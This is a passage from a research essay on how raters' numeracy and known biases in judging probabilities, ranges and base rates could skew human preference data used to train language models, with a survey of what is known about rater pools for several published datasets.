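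Words and numbers also differ in what they draw attention to. You might set a place for a friend who says there is "some chance" of coming to dinner, but not for one who says it is "doubtful", although both phrases describe a low probability. Psychologists call this property directionality. Numbers usually draw attention to the event happening, even when they are low. If a woman is called back after a mammogram, "cancer is unlikely" draws her attention to the prospect of being healthy, while "there is about a 7% chance that it is cancer" draws it to the disease.

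Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, showed how direction can affect a speaker's credibility. They asked 258 people to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser called a substantial rise "unlikely" or "likely", or put the chance at about 20% or about 70%. Participants then learned that they had acted on the forecast and whether the stock had risen or fallen. They rated the forecast's accuracy, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future, and the researchers combined these ratings into a credibility score.

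When the adviser had forecast a low chance of the stock rising and it rose anyway, people found the adviser who had said "20%" more credible than the one who had said "unlikely", by 0.96 standard deviations. When the stock fell, they found the adviser who had said "unlikely" more credible, by 0.80 standard deviations. At high probabilities, the format made no difference. A second experiment, with 601 people, showed the same pattern, with differences of 0.80 and 0.46. A general preference for numbers doesn't explain these results, because it would have favoured the numeric forecast in every case.

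Collins and Mandel argue that people hear "unlikely" as advice not to buy, and then credit or blame the adviser for it. They ruled out the possibility that participants took "unlikely" to mean something more extreme than the number, because participants in the second experiment put it at 48% on average, far above the 25% that the researchers had paired it with. An inconsistency in the article weakens their explanation, though. In the discussion they write that low numbers gave a less clear recommendation than low words, but in the results section they report the reverse.

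Raters usually judge an answer before anyone knows the outcome. Collins and Mandel cite earlier experiments by Jenkins and colleagues in which credibility did not differ significantly between formats at that stage. Direction could still influence raters by making an answer more or less reassuring. If a rater chose "cancer is unlikely" over "a 7% chance that it is cancer", the reason might be that the second answer draws attention to the possibility of cancer, not that it uses a percentage. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding a third answer, "a 93% chance that it is not cancer". Collins and Mandel did not compare participants by numeracy, so it is unknown whether less numerate people are more sensitive to direction.

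### The preference paradox and the rater's role

People tend to prefer receiving probabilities as numbers but giving them in words. Mandel and Irwin trace this "communication mode preference paradox" to several studies from 1988 onwards. Professionals also tend to use words when they give probabilities. Of the probabilistic forecasts that the US National Weather Service posted on Twitter, 99.9% used words. Andreadis and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 35% of obstetricians and gynaecologists said they routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests. In another survey, family doctors used numbers or graphics in 27% of the visits at which they described a patient's risk of heart disease.

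Mandel and Irwin give three reasons why speakers prefer words to numbers: words take less effort to produce, speakers doubt that their audience can handle numbers, and a vague forecast is harder to prove wrong.

Raters often did not ask the question and will not have to live with the answer. Although reading answers makes them receivers, who should lean towards numbers, raters who judge on behalf of an imagined user may start to think like speakers and ask whether that user could understand a percentage. Doctors' use of numbers is related both to their own numeracy and to how numerate they think the patient is. A highly numerate rater could therefore reject a number they understand themselves, because they expect others not to. Instructions could shift raters between these roles by asking "Which answer would you rather receive?" or "Which answer is better for the typical user?", but nobody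 appears to have tested whether this changes how raters judge probabilities.

The people who write example answers for the earlier stage of training are clearly speakers. If they share the usual habit of expressing uncertainty in words, a model may learn to prefer words before raters compare any answers.

### Two otherwise equal answers

Suppose a rater has to choose between "Cancer is unlikely" and "There is about a 7% chance that it is cancer", with the same explanation after each. More numerate raters would probably pick the number somewhat more often, but numeracy would be a poor predictor of any one rater's choice. The direct evidence that the preference reverses, with less numerate people favouring words, is the split in Gurmankin and colleagues' experiment. Dieckmann's larger but thinly spread sample did not show a reversal.

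The surveys of patients are compatible with a sizeable difference in preference between more and less numerate people. In the five samples where people picked one format or the other, 64% chose numbers. If half of these people were less numerate, and the more numerate half chose numbers 80% of the time, the less numerate half must have chosen them 48% of the time. Under those assumptions, less numerate people would be close to indifferent, and a reward model trained only on their ratings would learn almost nothing about whether to prefer numbers.

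Low numeracy could do more harm when both answers give a number but only one is right. Dieckmann's less numerate readers hardly adjusted their estimates when the stated probability changed, and raters like them might not care much whether an answer says 7% or 40%. Suppose that more numerate raters pick the correct figure 90% of the time and less numerate raters 60% of the time. If all the raters were more numerate, the correct answer would have a reward lead of ln 9, or about 2.2. If the two groups were equally represented, it would win 75% of the time and have a lead of ln 3, or about 1.1. Training on the mixed group's choices would still favour accurate figures, but with half the reward lead.

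## How people judge ranges and base rates

A range shows how certain an estimate is, and a base rate shows what the estimate is based on. Both are harder for a rater to judge than a single percentage. To judge a range, the rater has to weigh its precision against the chance that it contains the true value. An answer that starts from a base rate can be correct and still look badly wrong to a rater who has not done the calculation.

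### Narrow ranges that miss the truth

A wider range is more likely to contain the true value but less informative. A forecaster who expects inflation of about 5% next year could say "5%", "4–6%" or "2–20%". The last answer is the most likely to be right and the least useful. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness.

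They had already run three experiments on how people make the trade-off, published as *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995). In one of them, respondents compared two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987: 140–150 and 50–300. The researchers told them the correct number, 159, which the wide range contained and the narrow range missed by 9. Even so, 90% preferred the narrow range.

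Yaniv and Foster explain this by measuring error against the precision that the speaker claimed:

normalised error = |t − m| ÷ g

Here t is the true value, m is the middle of the range and g is its width. The narrow range has an error of |159 − 145| ÷ 10 = 1.4, and the wide one has an error of |159 − 175| ÷ 250 = 0.06. The wide range is much better on accuracy alone, but the model also includes a penalty that grows with width, and most respondents evidently minded a width of 250 more than a near miss. The middle of the narrow range was also slightly closer to the truth, so the narrow range was no worse for anyone who wanted a single number.

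The same formula penalises false precision. The ranges 120–140 and 130–132 have almost the same midpoint, but the formula gives them errors of about 1.5 and 14. Raters can apply that penalty only if they know the truth, and they usually give their verdict before it comes out. Yaniv and Foster note that listeners can reward an informative estimate as soon as they hear it, but can reward an accurate one only after they learn the truth.

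If raters chose as these respondents did, the Bradley-Terry formula would give the narrow range a reward advantage of ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.2. A model trained on that reward could learn to give ranges that are too narrow.

In one of the 1997 studies, 43 respondents gave ranges for 42 quantities, such as the height of Mount Everest, and tried to make each range wide enough to be 95% sure it contained the true value. Only 43% of the ranges did. To reach 95%, the median respondent would have had to make them 17 times as wide. In another study, respondents answered the same questions as if a friend had asked, at whatever level of precision felt comfortable. Their ranges were about as wide, so the request for 95% confidence seems to have made little difference. People who write example answers for models may well give ranges that are too narrow in the same way.

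Whether giving narrow ranges is a mistake depends on what the range is for. Mandelkern and a co-author defend narrow guesses as a reasonable compromise: when someone asks who will win the Republican nomination, "Trump" is a more informative answer than "Trump or DeSantis", though less likely to be right. A curious reader learns more about the size of the United Nations from 140–150 than from 50–300, but an engineer who needs to know the greatest load a bridge will carry is better off with a range that contains the true value. Once a speaker attaches a confidence level, a range can be too narrow whatever its purpose, because 95% ranges that are right 43% of the time are badly calibrated.

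The 1995 experiments predate the modern numeracy tests, so they cannot show whether numeracy affects this preference. Numeracy could weaken it if more numerate raters care more about calibration, or strengthen it if they simply enjoy a precise figure.

### What readers imagine inside a range

A reader given a range has to guess how likely the values between its ends are. Suppose a town gets 30 inches of rain in an average year, and there is a 95% chance that next year's total will be within 12 inches of that average. The chance that it will be within 6 inches of the average is about 67% if rainfall follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), but about 48% if every total in the range is equally likely.

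Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, found in three studies that lay readers differ widely in how they imagine likelihood is spread across a range. Readers were more likely to picture something like a bell curve if they were more numerate or if the range came with a best estimate. Simple graphs reduced the disagreement between readers. Raters should therefore agree more about what "about 7%, and probably between 5% and 10%" means than about what "between 5% and 10%" means.

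The rainfall example comes from *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* (Rinne and Mazzocco, 2013), which found a less clear link with numeracy. The researchers gave 194 university students a range for next year's rainfall in each of four fictitious towns. The ranges had a 60%, 75%, 90% or 95% chance of containing the total, and all four implied almost the same bell curve. The students estimated the chance that the total would fall within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average, and the researchers worked out which shape best fitted each student's estimates. The students also took a ten-question mathematics test, and the table compares those who scored 0–4 with those who scored 8–10.

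| Best-fitting shape | 60% range, low scorers | 60% range, high scorers | 95% range, low scorers | 95% range, high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 35% | 46% | 24% | 25% |
| Sharper peak than a bell curve | 54% | 28% | 41% | 22% |
| Flat | 11% | 25% | 35% | 52% |

High scorers were somewhat more likely than others to infer a bell curve from the 60% range, but not from the 95% range, where about half of them inferred a flat shape. Rinne and Mazzocco conclude that high scorers made better estimates overall. But for the two widest ranges, high scorers' estimates were about 8 percentage points too low on average, compared with 3.5 points for everyone else. Having taken a statistics course made no difference.

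The classification is rough because it rests on three quick guesses per range, and all the participants were students at a selective university. Still, the link between numeracy and how people read ranges looks weak. Mathematics scores accounted for only about 4% of the variation in error that the other factors did not explain, and higher scores went with more underestimation. Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing What You Want to See*, found that people's motives and worldviews also affected which values in a range they thought likely, even after the researchers controlled for numeracy. A highly numerate rater could therefore still read a wide range about a contentious topic in a self-serving way.

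### Unsure speakers and uncertain events

A speaker can express doubt about their own knowledge ("I am not sure") or describe an event as uncertain ("there is a 57% chance"). Teigen describes a similar division in vocabulary, in which words such as "sure" and "confident" usually refer to what someone knows, while "likely" and "chance" usually refer to things outside the speaker, such as frequencies and luck.

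*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 people, who received advice about uncertain events and then rated it or chose between advisers. Most of the studies used basketball or baseball games due to be played that day. Participants marked down advisers who said they were "not sure", but not those who gave ranges or numeric probabilities. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives an example of such a range, a forecast that two basketball teams would score between 197 and 217 points.

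The detailed results, quoted in the blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), suggest that it also matters whether the speaker gives a number. The table sorts the wordings by both features.

| | With a number | Without a number |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's own confidence | "I am X% confident that…": rated the same as a flat prediction | "I am not sure, but…": rated worse |
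| Uncertainty of the event | "There is a 57% chance that…": rated better | "Will probably win": rated worse. "More likely to win": rated no worse |

People judge an unsure speaker less harshly when the speaker gives a figure. They can also judge a speaker more harshly for using a vague word such as "probably", even when the word describes the event rather than the speaker's own doubt. Studies of raters should therefore vary doubt and vagueness separately. Comparing only "I'm not sure" with "a 57% chance" does not show whether raters dislike doubt or vagueness.

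In the last two studies, participants chose between two advisers, which is close to what raters do. When one adviser made a flat prediction and the other gave an approximate chance, about 83% chose the one who gave the chance, which corresponds to a reward lead of about 1.6. If raters behaved like this, a model trained on their choices would learn to put numbers on its uncertainty.

However, people may be more receptive to uncertain answers about sport than about other subjects. They know that a baseball game could go either way, so "the Cubs will win" sounds overconfident. They may expect a straight answer to a question about a date or a drug dose, because someone could look it up. Lohre (2020) raises a related possibility, that people find uncertainty more acceptable when it comes from the world than from the speaker's ignorance.

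Two large projects tested how people react to uncertainty about facts. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 4,249 people short texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some texts gave a single figure. Others added a range, or a statement that the figure was uncertain and could be higher or lower. The table shows how each addition changed trust, in standard deviations, across four experiments.

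| Added to the figure | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Statement that the figure is uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The statement of uncertainty was about the number, not the speaker's knowledge, yet it reduced trust much more than a range did. This again suggests that vagueness is part of the problem. A further experiment, on the BBC News website, showed some readers the unemployment rate with a range, "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range did not measurably change trust in the figure or in the statisticians behind it.

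*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern, with smaller effects, among 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly lowered trust in the figure but had no significant effect on trust in its source. By contrast, the paper cites another study in which a range around predicted COVID-19 deaths lowered trust in scientists.

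A range can also make advice more persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons tested this in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), a later series of 12 studies with 17,615 people, mostly sports fans predicting scores. In a typical study, participants made their own predictions, saw those of a statistical model, and chose which to submit for each game for a cash bonus. Some saw only the model's best guess, such as 45 points, while others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Adding the range made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the model's prediction. The effect went in this direction in nine of the ten sports studies and was statistically significant in five.

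The interval helped random forecasts as much as well-calibrated ones, whether or not participants had seen the adviser's past performance. Raters might likewise give a poor estimate extra credit because it comes with a range.

The width of a range made little difference in these experiments, probably because participants in the trust and advice studies saw only one kind of range. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled a range around the unemployment figure, readers did not find the figure any more or less uncertain, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. Yaniv and Foster's respondents, who strongly preferred the narrow range in the United Nations example, saw two ranges side by side, as raters do. Gaertig and Simmons cite research in which people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones when they could not easily check who was right. Raters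 may therefore accept a range in place of a single figure but still choose the narrower of two ranges.

Little is known about how numeracy affects these judgments. In their sports studies, Gaertig and Simmons tested participants' knowledge of the sport, not their numeracy. Van der Bles and colleagues measured numeracy and used it to check that their groups were comparable. Kerr and colleagues did not examine individual differences, and the one study they cite on numeracy and trust, by Gurmankin and colleagues, tested single probabilities. The closest evidence comes from small focus groups on breast screening, described in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. A confidence interval confused less-educated women and lowered their trust in the information, while more-educated women generally wanted to see it. Education is only a rough guide to numeracy, so these findings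 justify little more than testing how raters react to ranges.

### Neglecting the base rate

Suppose 1% of people have a disease. A test detects 80% of cases, but it also gives a false alarm for 10% of people without the disease. Someone tests positive and asks a model how likely they are to be ill. Among 1,000 people, the results would look like this:

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
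|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No disease | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Of the 107 people who test positive, 8 have the disease, so the chance is about 7.5%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(disease given a positive test) = (0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.008 ÷ 0.107 ≈ 0.075

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to judge a case by its particulars and ignore how common the condition is. Someone who makes this mistake may give the test's detection rate, 80%, as the answer. They have read along the top row of the table (8 of 10) instead of down the first column (8 of 107). Answering 20% to the Berlin test's mushroom question is the same mistake.

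Research on how people judge causes suggests why they are drawn to the top row. *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency* (Cooper and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2020) describes a common strategy of looking only at cases where the cause is present and checking how often the effect follows. Here the disease is the cause and the positive test is the effect, so people using this strategy compare 8 with 2. They leave out the 99 healthy people who also tested positive, who make the correct answer so low.

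A rater who thinks this way and has to choose between two answers will recognize "about 80%" as their own and take "about 7.5%" for a blunder. The correct figure is less than a tenth of what they expect, and it may make the test seem worthless, even though the positive result has raised the chance of disease more than sevenfold, from 1%. The answer of 80% would be right only if a third of the people who took the test had the disease. Reading the question more carefully may not help, because the 80% figure appears in the question and seems to confirm the wrong answer.

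If 60% of raters chose the wrong answer, 80%, for this reason and the rest chose 7.5%, the wrong answer would have the same reward lead as the bare assertion in the earlier mammogram example. Training could then widen that lead just as much.

### What natural frequencies change

Natural frequencies are counts that follow one group of people through each step: "Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without it, 99 test positive." To find how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease, the reader only has to add 8 and 99 and compare the total with 8. A reader given percentages has to work out which steps are needed, then do two multiplications, a subtraction, an addition and a division.

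Counts don't have this advantage when each group is scaled to 100 separately, as in "80 of every 100 people with the disease test positive, and so do 10 of every 100 without it." These numbers don't show that healthy people outnumber sick people by 99 to 1, so the reader still has to bring in the base rate.

Natural frequencies should also make it easier to see which group a proportion refers to. According to Cooper and Vallée-Tourangeau, people often lose track of the denominator when one group is part of another, and they judge more accurately when a display emphasises the right one. One such display is the icon array, a grid of small figures with the affected people highlighted. Earlier research they cite found that icon arrays improve understanding of health risks and especially help the less numerate. But a risk looked more serious in an array of 1,000 figures than in an equivalent array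 of 100, and less serious in an array than in numerals.

Less numerate raters have the most room to improve, but they may not gain the most from natural frequencies written out in a sentence. They still have to find the total who test positive, 107, and work out what 8 out of 107 amounts to. That may be too much for some of them, since many adults struggle even to rank simple proportions. A model can help by finishing the calculation: "So about 8 of the 107 people who test positive have the disease, or roughly 1 in 13."

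The link with numeracy is clearer for base rates than for ranges. Cooper and Vallée-Tourangeau cite four studies in which more numerate people were more accurate on problems that call for Bayes' rule. Part of this link arises because numeracy tests include such problems. A rater who fails the mushroom question, for example, has already shown difficulty with base rates. But the four studies measured whether people reached the right answer, not which of two finished answers they preferred, so a rater who could not derive 7.5% might still recognise a good explanation of it.

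An experiment could check this by asking some raters to compare "80%" with a bare "7.5%", and others to compare "80%" with "7.5%" plus natural frequencies. If the frequencies changed less numerate raters' choices, developers could reduce the problem by changing how models explain such answers rather than who rates them. If not, the make-up of the rater pool could determine which answer earns the higher reward. Suppose more numerate raters choose 7.5% in 70% of comparisons and less numerate raters in 30%. A pool of only more numerate raters would give 7.5%, the correct answer, a reward lead of about 0.85. An evenly mixed pool would give it no lead, and a pool with a less numerate majority would teach the model to say 80%.

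## Who rates model answers, and what is known of their numeracy

The second premise is that rater pools contain enough people of lower numeracy to matter. Numeracy scores from working raters would settle this, but no developer appears to have published any, so the available evidence is less direct. Developers have described how they recruited raters for several well-known datasets, and a few asked their raters about education. Psychologists have also tested workers on one of the websites that supplied those raters.

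### Where the raters came from

OpenAI hired its InstructGPT contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the training-data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. Ten had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, seven had a master's, and two had only finished high school. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups (22% each), followed by Americans (17%).

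Anthropic recruited most of the raters for HH-RLHF on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the company invited US workers who held the site's "Masters" qualification and soon found that about 20 of them were producing some 80% of the data. Anthropic kept the best of these 20 and added freelancers from Upwork, forming a regular team of around 30. A larger group of MTurk workers mostly did red-teaming (trying to provoke harmful answers). Of the 28 regular workers who answered a survey, 71% had a degree, compared with 64% of 115 people in the larger group.

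When 20 people produce most of a dataset, the average numeracy of online workers is a poor guide to theirs. In the OECD's survey, a quarter of adults were at Level 1 or below in numeracy. A random draw of 20 adults would include five of them on average, but anywhere from two to nine would be unsurprising. Two companies that recruited in the same way could therefore end up with teams with quite different numeracy.

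OpenAssistant, an open-source project, relied on volunteers instead. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 people took part, though a small number contributed a large share of the data. The 270 who answered a survey were 89% male, with a median age of 26 and widely varying education. The organisers announced the survey on the project's chat server and expected active contributors to be more likely to reply. The respondents are therefore a biased sample of the volunteers, but perhaps a reasonable guide to those who contributed most.

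Later projects tried to make raters more diverse. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes its 1,500 participants as a large and demographically diverse sample. They were still unusually well educated. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with 530 of the same people, notes that both samples lean towards university graduates. The Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), aims to bring a broader set of voices into training. Raters in both projects were asked to start conversations about values. Movva and colleagues note that some Community Alignment raters also explained their choices in writing. Those explanations could show whether raters mention numbers as a reason for their choices, but not how well the raters understand numbers. A pool of raters from many countries and with many political views may also fail to cover the full range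 of numeracy.

LMArena is a public website where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. Its voters are self-selected and usually judge answers to their own questions. Anthropic's workers and PRISM's participants also started their own conversations, so they were closer to being receivers than the InstructGPT contractors, who mostly judged answers to other people's prompts.

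| Dataset | Raters | How they were chosen | Recorded background | Known test of quantitative skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | Handling of sensitive content; agreement with researchers | 89% of 19 respondents had a degree | None |
| HH-RLHF | About 30 regular workers and a larger group | Quality of their conversations | 71% of 28 regular workers and 64% of 115 others had a degree | None |
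| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 volunteers | Self-selected | Varied education | None |
| Llama 2 | Annotators working for Meta | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing | None known | None |
| PRISM | 1,500 participants | Demographic diversity | Mostly well educated | None |
| Community Alignment | Annotators discussing values | To broaden the voices represented | Some raters' reasons for their choices | None |
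| HelpSteer3 | Annotators from two outside companies | Degree, work experience or language, depending on the task | Qualifications for the task | None |
| LMArena | Users of the website | Self-selected | None known | None |

Developers have collected personal information about their raters. Anthropic asked about sexual orientation and disability. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which describes DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, breaks its British raters down by household income and education. A numeracy test of two or three questions would have lengthened such a survey only slightly.

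Most of the detail about commercial models' raters dates from 2022 and 2023. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) searched the public documentation of six model families from five companies for details of how they collect human feedback. OpenAI gave no further information about its annotators after the InstructGPT paper. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention outside platforms that manage its data workers, whose tasks include choosing the preferred output. Google's report on the first Gemini model mentions diversity of gender, age and ethnicity, but only for "certain" projects, and gives no details of training or screening. The raters of today's models could be more or less numerate than those in the table.

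### What the screening tests examine

Many raters had to pass a test before they could start work. The known tests select mainly for skill with language and good judgment about sensitive subjects, rather than for numeracy.

OpenAI assessed candidates for InstructGPT on four things:

1. how often they agreed with researchers about which texts were sensitive,
2. how often they agreed with researchers when ranking answers,
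3. how well they wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and
4. which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

Ouyang and colleagues used flexible cutoffs of 75% agreement for the first two tests and a score of 6 out of 7 for the third. The ranking test could select for numeracy indirectly, since the researchers were presumably comfortable with numbers, but only weakly if few of the answers contained numbers. For example, if 5% of the comparisons depended on a number, a candidate who disagreed with the researchers on all of those could still reach 75% by agreeing on 79% of the rest.

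OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them. These contractors agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, so screening did not make raters more consistent. Agreement is also weak evidence of understanding, because raters can share the same mistake, such as believing that a positive result from a test that detects 80% of cases means an 80% chance of disease.

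*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes two common checks on raters: whether they agree with each other and whether they agree with experts. Comparing raters with experts could catch errors about probability if the experts had worked through some probability questions.

Anthropic selected its workers by reading samples of their writing rather than filtering them by agreement, because it guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be good judges of answers. Its researchers later found that they agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time. They had also tried having workers review each other's conversations, but workers who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Removing raters with low scores could therefore have excluded some of the people most willing to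 ask hard questions, including quantitative ones.

Meta tested its Llama 2 annotators on grammar, reading comprehension and writing, according to the passage Chalkidis quotes. *Llama 2* (2023) describes the annotators' work as key to improving the model.

Selecting raters with language tests probably raises their average numeracy somewhat. Silverstein and colleagues found that people with larger vocabularies tended to score higher on numeracy tests. If writing skill and numeracy correlated at 0.4, and a developer kept the half of its applicants who wrote best, the pool's average numeracy would rise by about a third of a standard deviation. That is a useful gain, but many raters would still be less numerate than the average original applicant.

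Working conditions and instructions also affect how raters treat numbers. MTurk pays by the task, which encouraged Anthropic's workers to have quicker conversations and gave those able to check a percentage a financial reason not to. Anthropic also warned workers that models invent figures, giving the example of an answer claiming that 70% of owners with several pets have problems between them, and told them to "always be suspicious of strong factual claims and statistics." A highly numerate rater who followed this advice might reject a correct figure, so a preference against numbers in HH-RLHF would not by itself be a sign of low numeracy. Anthropic asked workers to check facts but did not expect much checking, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

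OpenAssistant's guidelines were stricter on this point. Volunteers were supposed to research whether an answer was accurate, and to skip it if they could not tell. They were also supposed to penalise answers that lacked adequate caveats, and to rank an admission of not knowing below a correct answer but above an incorrect one. These are sensible rules for rewarding honest uncertainty, but volunteers can apply the last one only if they can tell whether a figure is right.

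### Inferring numeracy from education

Without numeracy test scores for raters, the closest substitute is their level of education. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) says that human labelers are supposed to have a suitable level of education and excellent English, and gives Sparrow as an example.

The OECD's survey showed that education is a fairly good guide to numeracy across a whole population. A pool of raters in which 70% or more have degrees therefore probably has a smaller share of people who struggle with simple percentages than the general public does. This is evidence against the second premise.

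Education is a weaker indicator of numeracy when nearly everyone in a pool is educated. The correlation between the two was 0.21 among the Dutch newspaper readers. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone whose education is one standard deviation above average would still have a 41% chance of below-average numeracy at that correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, which may be more realistic for a mixed population, the chance would be 28%.

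The education figures are also uncertain. Fewer than half of the InstructGPT contractors answered the survey, and those who did may not be typical. The OpenAI and Anthropic surveys were anonymous, so nobody can use them to check whether raters with more education chose different answers. The surveys also give each respondent equal weight, whereas raters who make more comparisons have more influence on training, and the most prolific raters can differ from the rest. The skill that a degree represents also varies by country. Many of the InstructGPT contractors came from the Philippines and Bangladesh, neither of which took part in the OECD's survey, so its averages for graduates may not apply to them.

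### Specialist raters

Some developers now match raters to the subject. The clearest published example is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from Nvidia. Scale AI supplied the raters for general questions, science and technology, and code, and the translation company Translated supplied those for other languages. Raters needed a relevant degree for science and technology, experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency for other languages. Three to five raters judged each pair of answers independently, and Nvidia averaged the three scores that agreed most. For HH-RLHF, by contrast, a small team of generalists rated answers on any topic they liked.

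A science degree is a better sign of numeracy than a degree in general, since science graduates did better in the OECD survey. But the requirement for a science degree does not cover every answer that contains a probability. A patient's question about a mammogram, for example, might be classed as general and go to raters with no relevant training.

Hiring professionals in other fields may improve raters' numeracy less. A physician would know what a callback after a mammogram involves, and a lawyer would know which facts bear on the outcome of a case, but neither is necessarily good with probabilities. The physician assistants' Berlin scores showed this for medicine. A developer that wants better judgments of risk would do well to test its specialists' numeracy too.

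Developers do not publish how much of their current rating work specialists do, so the share is unknown. One open dataset shows that specialists do some rating, but it gives little indication of how much they do at the companies that build the leading models. Chalkidis found that recent documents seldom disclose how companies collect human feedback.

He also describes a growing reliance on data generated by models, which compare or write answers according to principles set by their developer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this moves decisions from the people who contribute data to the judging model and whoever writes its instructions. Where that happens, the numeracy of a few employees who write the instructions could matter more than that of a large pool of raters. Their influence would be easier to check, because a researcher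 can read an instruction about probabilities.

### How online workers score

The best scores come from the 600 MTurk workers on whom Silverstein and colleagues tried out their Numeric Understanding Measures.

| Test | Possible scores | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric Understanding Measure, adaptive | 1–9 | 4.70 | 1.49 |
| Numeric Understanding Measure, four questions | 0–4 | 1.84 | 1.17 |
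| Berlin Numeracy Test, adaptive | 1–4 | 2.32 | 1.19 |
| An eight-question test by Weller and colleagues | 0–8 | 5.30 | 1.98 |

The Berlin result is the easiest to interpret, because educated people should split evenly across the test's four levels and average 2.5. These workers averaged slightly less, even though the answers are available online. Their scores were a little more spread out than an even split would produce, which suggests that relatively many workers were at the top and bottom levels. 48% correctly answered the first question of the adaptive measure.

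Another task resembles rating an answer that leaves out a base rate. Participants read that a toothpaste reduced gum inflammation by 50%, then chose which of six pieces of information would best help them judge how much a person could benefit. The right choice was the risk for people who do not use the toothpaste, because halving a tiny risk helps very little. Only 26% chose it, not far above the 17% expected from guessing.

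*The Numeric Understanding Measures (NUM)*, the manuscript version of the same study by Silverstein, Bjälkebring and colleagues, also lists how hard each question is relative to MTurk workers' abilities. For each question, the table gives the ability percentile at which a worker has an even chance of answering correctly.

| What the question asks for | Percentile at which half succeed |
|---|---|
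| Double a small percentage risk | 0.4 |
| Convert a share of a class into a percentage | 4.6 |
| Convert a count of ill people into a percentage | 13.8 |
| Combine fractions to find an unknown length | 70.2 |
| Find the chance that a poisonous fish is red, given a base rate | 97.1 |
| Find the chance of catching a cold within two years, given the chance for one | 98.9 |

Some workers above each point answer wrongly and some below it answer correctly, so the percentiles are not failure rates. Still, most of these workers can handle a simple percentage, but a typical worker has little chance of solving a problem that requires a base rate. The fish question has the same structure as the mushroom question in the Berlin test and the question about a positive test for a disease.

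No one has given online workers and the general population the same numeracy test on a large scale, so the two groups are hard to compare. Silverstein and colleagues cite a study in which American MTurk workers did not differ significantly from the US population on a 16-question test of general cognitive ability. Among the least numerate, online workers may be stronger. In the national survey cited earlier, 30% of Americans could not convert 20 in 100 into a percentage, while mainly the weakest MTurk workers struggled with a similar conversion. According to an older OECD estimate, 29% of US adults can manage only simple operations such as counting and sorting.

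Online workers also seem to do better than the public on the bat-and-ball question, partly because of practice. *Upon Repeated Reflection* (Woike, 2019) cites a sample of online participants in which 41% of those who had never seen the question got it right, compared with 74% of those who had. In the national sample described earlier, 14% of American adults got it right. In Woike's own experiment, MTurk workers were no more likely to solve it than members of a commercial survey panel who had seen it less often.

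Prior exposure to test questions is a particular problem when testing paid raters. In one sample of MTurk workers with the Masters qualification, which Anthropic required of its recruits, 94% had already encountered the Cognitive Reflection Test. Workers discuss tasks on forums, at least one of which listed the answers. In another study, experienced workers did better on the original questions but not on altered versions, so they seem to have remembered the solutions without learning the method. Other researchers whom Woike cites are less worried, having found that scores rose with exposure but still predicted other abilities as well as before, and that workers who took the test twice kept much the same rank (a correlation of 0.81). A developer could therefore use a familiar test to identify its more numerate raters, but would need new questions to measure how numerate they are.

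These studies cover people who chose to take surveys for money, and a company's raters may be more or less numerate than they are. If raters are similar, the second premise holds better for some kinds of answer than for others. Few raters would be unable to read "a 7% chance", so misunderstanding of percentages would affect many labels only in an unusually weak pool. Nearly everyone, however, would have difficulty with base rates. If a developer dismissed the less numerate half of the pool, most of the remaining raters still could not work out that a positive test means a 7.5% chance of disease.

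## What recorded human preferences show about hedged answers

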